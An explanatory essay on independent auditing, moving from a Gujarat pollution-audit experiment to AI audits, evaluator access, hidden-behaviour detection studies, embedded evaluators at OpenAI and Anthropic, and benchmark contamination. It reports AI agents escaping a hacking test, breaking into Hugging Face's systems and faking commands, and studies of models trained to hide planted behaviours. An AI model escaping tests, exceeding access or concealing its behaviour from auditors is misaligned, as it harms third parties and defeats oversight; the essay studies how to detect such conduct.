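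Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual arrangement reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new arrangement reduced this gap by 23.4 points, or 81%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong an auditor's report was as evidence, assuming the colleges were always right and auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Under the usual arrangement, 44.3% of readings were violations, and auditors passed 28.8 ÷ 44.3, or 65%, of them. A report of compliance was therefore only 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5, times as likely for a compliant reading as for a violation. Under the new arrangement, auditors passed about 14% of violations, so this likelihood ratio rose to about 7. Reports had the same format in both groups, so a reader could not have used the format to tell which were more reliable.

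Some firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the new scheme than at a plant outside it, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction. A few extreme readings at plants outside the scheme account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

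Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times. More accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected serious consequences.

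### Which change mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. Auditors who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money. With checks alone, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, because plants would still have chosen their own auditors. With random assignment alone, the old price would not have covered the cost of taking the measurements.

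The bonus began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the scheme then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. But the researchers did not randomise who got the bonus within the scheme, so another change affecting those plants at the same time could also explain the jump.

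Italy offers a partial test of random assignment. Italian mayors effectively chose the accountants who audited their town's budget until a 2011 law replaced that choice with a random draw. The draw took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ended, and the national rules on auditors' pay stayed the same. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched. After the switch, net budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mostly because towns collected more property tax.

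Besides breaking the link between mayor and auditor, the law brought in many new auditors and ended reappointments, and Vannutelli finds signs that both of these changes mattered. The study measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audit reports, and these auditors also advised the towns on their budgets. Still, it suggests that random assignment can help without an accuracy bonus, at least where national rules keep fees within a narrow range.

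In 2015 Gujarat adopted something close to this combination. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors and plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says that the new guidelines also require a second check of the auditors' work. India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines.

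AI companies usually decide which outside evaluators to admit, much as the factories chose their auditors, but the Gujarat scheme would be harder to copy for AI. Pollution has legal limits and standard measurement methods, and another team can repeat a reading in a short visit. Many AI evaluations have no agreed pass mark, and repeating one may take weeks of expert work. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but far fewer companies build leading AI models and few organisations can audit them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial accounting. That would suit AI audits but also give auditor and company more time to become close.

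### What an AI auditor can see

Gujarat's auditors could take their own samples of what left the plant. The access a company provides determines what an AI auditor can examine. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, which may include its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers its layers compute between input and output). Grey-box access falls between the two and may include the probabilities the model gave to different answers. Companies resist giving deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and private data.

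In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the value of access with that of data and compute. They simulated audits in which a small neural network, called a probe, learned the auditor's job from examples with known answers. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which they used as a proxy for compute.

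In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A simple calculation shows why queries matter so much here. Suppose a model says yes to half the people in each group, and an auditor compares the two groups using two queries from each. The standard error of the estimated gap is

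√(0.25 / 2 + 0.25 / 2) = 0.5

which makes the estimate almost useless. With 50 queries from each group, it falls to 0.1. The gap is a fact about the model's outputs, so an auditor who has seen enough of them learns little more by looking inside.

*Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that make clinical predictions. A language model that could query the network and use a calculator found and measured departures from a reference without needing the network's weights. A few lines of code did just as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for.

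Access mattered far more when the developer might cheat. In the second task that Goyal and colleagues simulated, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer flipped between yes and no but looked about equally confident. The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

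A probe given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much compute it had. On average across all amounts of data and compute, the model's raw score for its answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps traces of the input that later layers have lost.

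Together these gains raise the average to only about 0.69, so access was necessary but did not make detection reliable. The simulated developer also passed on genuine activations from the wrong input. A more determined developer could try to invent activations that fit the query, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder than changing an answer but did not simulate.

### Trading access for data

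The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked the model whether a statement was true, and an instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe judged whether the reply was a lie without seeing the instruction. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 when it had plenty of data.

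These results help explain the level curves that Goyal and colleagues use to compare resources. The researchers train and test a probe with every combination of access, data and compute, then draw curves joining the combinations that give the same audit quality, as a contour line joins points at the same height. If access rises along a curve as data falls, an auditor can trade one for the other. If the curve runs parallel to the data axis, more data doesn't help.

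Average scores for lie detection show a possible trade. The figure for 100 transcripts without hidden layers follows from the reported gain of about 0.17:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer does slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A company that refused to reveal any layers could therefore make up for most of the loss by supplying 30 times as many transcripts. But each reply must be reliably labelled as a lie or not, and real auditors may not have thousands of labelled transcripts. With only the text of the replies, the score ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so access helped much more with the Mistral model. In the manipulation task,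 extra data and compute did not help an auditor who saw only yes or no, so they could not make up for the limited access.

The published curves are less precise than they look because, for each combination of resources, they show the best of 64 runs, chosen by score on the test questions. This favours combinations whose results vary widely between runs, just as publishing the best of 25 equal models rewards luck. Better audit methods could also achieve more with the same resources.

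A more serious problem was that the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one new setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes did no better than guessing for two of the models. Access to hidden layers made detection slightly worse in that setting. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive rather than signs of lying in general.

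The probes also had help that a real auditor would lack. In the fairness and manipulation tasks, they learned from more than a thousand other models whose true answers the researchers knew, while a human audit team may have only one model to study and no known answers to learn from. But people can read internal documents, question staff and change their plans when something looks odd, which a probe cannot do. The small models in these two tasks took only five numbers as input, so the results are weak evidence of how many queries an audit of a large AI system would need.

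### Looking for an unknown problem

Goyal and colleagues specified what each probe should look for, but auditors often have to find a problem that nobody has described. A 2025 auditing game tested whether teams could do this by planting an objective in a language model. Teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team that could only send queries did not. This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it does not show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. One team's failure also does not prove that queries could never be enough.

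In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations.

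The most useful tools were black-box. One of them gives the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format. It did not help when the agent had to write each text itself, but the success rate rose to 58.0% when a second AI model wrote many varied texts and ran them all. White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

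This is consistent with the results of the auditing game, because none of the agent's tools gave it the training data. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good evidence its tools supplied. A skilled team might get more from the same white-box tools. Even the best black-box tools helped little with the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

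Extra records may not help AI auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave them earlier transcripts from the model under investigation and found no convincing benefit, though it tried only one kind of transcript.

Experiments with planted behaviours also depend on whether the planting worked. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all their main models, versions of Meta's Llama, showed the intended behaviour more than the original did. They also released versions of a smaller model, Qwen. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a preregistered check of 13 of these. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. Only seven passed, so if an auditor found nothing in one of the other six, the behaviour may have been weak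 or absent.

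## Outside audits of AI companies: design, law and practice

Researchers decide how much an auditor may see in an experiment, but at an AI company a contract or law has to settle that, along with who pays the auditor and what the auditor may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for such audits. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to head policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes independent audits. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI companies and could gain work if the plan succeeds.

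### A plan for auditing whole companies

Under the plan, auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security. They also evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Suppose a company reports that it released a model because the model scored low on a test of hacking skill. Auditors could verify the score by repeating a sample of the company's tests. They could evaluate the decision by reading the release checklist to see whether the company waited for the result, as its policy required.

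An audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies, so a company can easily pass an audit against its own vague policy. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to choose their own measures. They worry that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise", much like the audits Power described in British public services.

An audit can also be accurate about one model but give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. Auditors may examine the main product while a riskier model runs inside the company. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply to what customers use. Components that are safe on their own may be dangerous in combination. And a company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights poorly guarded. Their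 plan therefore covers the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
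| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

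The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for published test results. Auditors at AAL-1 mostly accept the company's statements without checking them, while those at AAL-2 should be able to detect a company that publishes only its favourable results, which outsiders can rarely do. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, but that the two higher levels needed further research. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and nobody yet knows how often an AI audit at any level would miss a serious problem.

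To protect independence, the plan would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people who move between an auditor and an AI company to wait before working on audits. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, as in the Gujarat scheme that made pollution auditors more truthful. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw a negative conclusion from the refusal. This would make the economists' advice about silence a professional duty. The advice would work better for auditors than for ordinary readers because auditors know exactly what they asked for.

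Companies might accept outside audits because investors insist on them. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that firms investing billions of dollars in AI companies would want to know about hidden risks, and that a listed company that had skipped audits could face lawsuits if its share price collapsed after an accident. But investors mainly need to know what could cost them money, and a company can harm the public without losing much of its value.

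### What the law requires

New York City already requires audits of AI systems, but only those that employers use in hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen people unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must post a summary of the results.

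For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers. The students found them for 18 employers, fewer than 5%. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a posted summary has no such tool or is hiding a bad result.

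The city's enforcement did little to distinguish the two. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, but a company can comply by reporting that none did. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law defines these narrowly, centring on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point out that this definition did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

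No federal law requires outside audits of the leading AI developers, though some bills in Congress would. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026, and any bill Congress has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

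In late September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised, among other things, to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Reuters reports that the one-page document has no rules for conducting the reviews. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise after either a week or a year of outside testing.

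### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what a company may agree to when no law sets the terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their agreement with OpenAI in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. The three expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

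The agreement limited the auditors to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had received and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had requested the question of whether the test itself contributed to the agents' behaviour, and it also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

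The investigators could not query the internal model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to rely on the data OpenAI supplied on request. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set on the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300.

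To test whether this set was complete, the investigators randomly chose 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to check evidence that a company has selected, but the list of messages also came from OpenAI, so the check could not reveal messages missing from that list. The investigators separately looked for signs of other communication and thought they had missed only a small share.

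OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the investigation's general scope and terms. The private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

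The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Nine OpenAI staff members spoke with them in some depth, and they praise the staff for answering questions openly.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. AI agents did much of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but they didn't notice some of the agents' errors for a while and expect that others remain. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. If that model tends to excuse such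 behaviour, that could have affected the analysis.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had more formal control over METR's text. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Audit cards ask for this kind of disclosure.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are supposed to stay longer and see more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring them into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access."

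Anthropic's first partner is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to follow models through training, observe how the company makes decisions, and talk to staff directly. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, and embedded evaluators can also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will work with other developers.

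OpenAI announced four partners on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The newsletter thezvi quotes much of what OpenAI and the assessors have said about the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
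| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | METR sets priorities within that run; the scope of a second, broader study is still under discussion |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, then about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training by looking inside models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

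The Transluce assessment comes closest to checking published evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will work on site and study how well OpenAI's tests measure behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is a question of construct validity, which an outsider could not answer from the scores alone. But according to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so the public might not learn what Transluce finds about a similar model.

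ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI is giving the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Critics replied that this was much less than an employee has. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio's site, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She also thought that only two of the four groups could really talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

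Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams, and can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

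METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. The arrangement therefore leaves out much of the second task in Brundage and colleagues' plan, even though assessors will see many documents that an AAL-2 auditor would want.

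Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made some of the strongest criticisms. All three had been closely involved with the investigation by METR and Redwood. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for dismissing them was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers regard the new arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that it makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

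Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees may become more careful about talking to assessors, which would make interviews less useful. But a company needs to be able to punish real leaks, and an assessor who could not promise to protect secrets would get very little access.

### Who decides what gets published?

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets or that evaluators could take information to rivals. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared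 to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could block Faculty's first reports, at least for a time. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

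Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

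The rule about employees has a reasonable purpose, since a casual remark can be mistaken and the employee may not speak for the company. It also lets OpenAI keep an inconvenient fact out of a report when the only evidence is what an employee said. The right to report a refusal only partly remedies this, because readers would learn that something was missing but not whether OpenAI was protecting a secret training method or hiding a safety failure.

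Such disputes are hard to avoid, according to one of Reuters's sources, because the details a company most wants to protect can be the same ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a training method may be valuable to competitors and also be the reason the model learned to cheat.

### Paying for independence

Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In the long term, it wants governments or a common pool to provide the money. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year from each, which would pay for about 200 AAL-2 audits at the lowest price Brundage and colleagues suggest, though the companies describe the money as an investment in capacity, not a fee for audits.

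On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence: AI companies should not own or govern it, its pay should not depend on its findings, and it should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture seems to fail the last condition because it also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI to businesses. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either company's press release. In Accenture's favour, a large consulting firm with many other clients could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator could.

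METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic said it was discussing a role for METR that METR would fund. But METR has said that its free use of AI models and its access to unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence.

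Such ties are hard to avoid while only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist and most people with the right skills have worked with or for the companies. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that writes mainly for the company's own researchers is working partly as a contractor.

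### Close access or distance

The best argument for working inside a company is that some evidence exists only there. An outsider can test a released model but cannot count the runs the company left out of its system card or ask an engineer why a test was dropped. An insider can also notice that a set of evidence is incomplete, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, and ask for the rest. Von Arx adds that interviews can reveal problems the evaluator had not thought to look for.

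This argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic choose who comes in and can avoid evaluators they expect to be difficult. They also negotiate which questions the evaluators study. Even an honest evaluator who wants to return has a reason to be gentle, whether or not anyone asks for it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood disclosed the pressure, but readers still cannot tell how the report would have read without it.

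To protect trade secrets, the companies have considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would make evaluators more dependent on their host company, because they would lose more by offending it. It would also make it harder to compare two companies' practices directly. Another proposal would have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which could make other staff reluctant to speak frankly.

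Outside evaluators who publish freely avoid some of these pressures, but companies can still limit their time with a model before its release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the biology skills of its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common. After a model's release, outsiders can test it for as long as they like, but any harm may already have begun.

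Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal duty would change this. A law could set the minimum time and access that evaluators get, so they would not have to earn them by being agreeable. New York's hiring law shows that a legal duty can fail if each company decides for itself whether the duty applies.

Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal with many independent auditors who see less. Using both seems better than using either alone. Embedded evaluators could establish facts that only insiders can check, such as how many versions a company tested. Independent auditors could test the released model without needing the company's goodwill, and could dispute the embedded team's conclusions if they looked wrong.

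### Few audits and no answer key

If evaluators publish a transcript in which an agent breaks into another company's systems, readers can see that it happened without knowing how often such evaluators are right. But a clean report, one that finds no problem, is useful only if the evaluators would probably have found a problem had there been one. Suppose companies without serious problems always get clean reports. If audits catch half of all serious problems, a company without one is twice as likely to get a clean report as a company with one. If audits catch 90%, it is ten times as likely.

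Nobody knows the catch rate for embedded evaluations. In Gujarat, engineering colleges could measure the same chimneys again and count how often the auditors had been wrong. There is no similar second measurement for whether training taught a model to work against its developers, and there are very few audits to learn from. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced five embedded evaluators between them. Imagine that each produces one report and that later events somehow prove all five right. A method that gives the wrong answer 45% of the time would still get five right in a row with probability

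0.55⁵ ≈ 5%

so even this perfect record would leave a great deal of doubt. Ruling out an error rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 correct reports in a row. The calculation also treats the audits as a random sample, whereas the companies helped to choose both the evaluators and the topics.

Companies could get an answer sooner by testing the auditors. A company could give an auditor records that include incidents it has already investigated, without pointing them out, and count how many the auditor finds. In a small example from METR and Redwood's work, an automated search of the transcripts for faked commands found 96 cases, but the investigators discovered that it had missed several others and warned that the true number was probably higher. This kind of test could make auditors look better than they are, because incidents that a company already knows about may be easier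 to find than those it has missed.

Two teams can also study the same question separately. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for undermining their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so their findings may overlap. If they contradict each other on a point, at least one is wrong, and each can ask to see what the other relied on. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both teams will work from records OpenAI supplied and would miss whatever those records leave out.

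## Verifying an evaluation without publishing everything

An evaluator who publishes test questions lets outsiders find errors in the answer key, but the questions can end up in the training data of later models. Some questions are too dangerous to publish because the answers would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. For these, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators created and validated the dataset, perhaps with made-up examples. For ordinary tests, it suggests publishing some of the questions and leaving the rest with an impartial third party. The hidden share probably has to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

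### What a gap between public and hidden scores reveals

Suppose a model answers 90% of 400 public questions correctly but only 80% of 100 hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.043

so the 10-point gap is more than two standard errors. If the evaluators split one pool of questions at random, the model had probably seen the public ones, or close copies, in training. Without a random split, the hidden questions may simply be harder. With only 100 hidden questions, a gap below about 8 points could also be chance, so this test would miss moderate contamination.

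*CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's results on the public form of a benchmark with its results on a private set of control questions. The advantage on the public form was 0.187 for models trained on the leaked test and about zero (−0.012) for models trained only on legitimate data. But when the leaked material was a paraphrase of the test, the advantage was −0.091, so a contaminated model can look cleaner than one trained only on legitimate data.

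The benchmark in *GIM* (2026) has a public and a private part, and 47 model configurations scored almost the same on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is good evidence that seeing the public questions gave no model a large advantage, but weaker evidence that the benchmark is sound. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-scan datasets, warns that people routinely confuse these two conclusions.

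Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five ways answers can reach a model and argue that hiding the questions blocks only one, training on the questions themselves. A model may have trained on the published case reports used to write a private medical test. It may have already learned the outcome of an event it is asked to forecast. It may have learned a type of puzzle so well that changing the names and numbers makes little difference, or it may look up the answer during the test. All four can raise public and hidden scores without creating a gap between them.

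Hidden questions can also leak during testing. If a third party sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The developer could hand over the model instead, but few companies would give an outsider their most valuable files.

### A signed run, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run a test when neither side will show the other its files. It uses an enclave (or trusted execution environment), a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. It also uses cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Any change to a file changes its fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same fingerprint.

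1. The enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a record of that software and key.
2. The company and the auditor each check the signature. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their fingerprints, runs the test and outputs a single overall score.
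4. The hardware signs a record linking the fingerprints to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. When customers later use the model in another enclave, that enclave first checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log.

If the company has released the model's weights, anyone can skip the last step and compute the fingerprint from them. This check would have shown immediately that the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick was not the one ranked on Chatbot Arena.

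The company also has to commit to a model before it sees the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification procedure in which the provider receives the audit data first, so it could train a model to pass that audit. Auditors can be held to a similar rule. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a funding agency publishes fingerprints of its approved model, scoring rubric and prompt in advance, so it cannot change them later without detection.

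Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in an enclave on Amazon hardware that could not use graphics processors (GPUs). It ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's text gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches its price for ordinary processors without an enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%, so the signed score was for a weaker model than the original.

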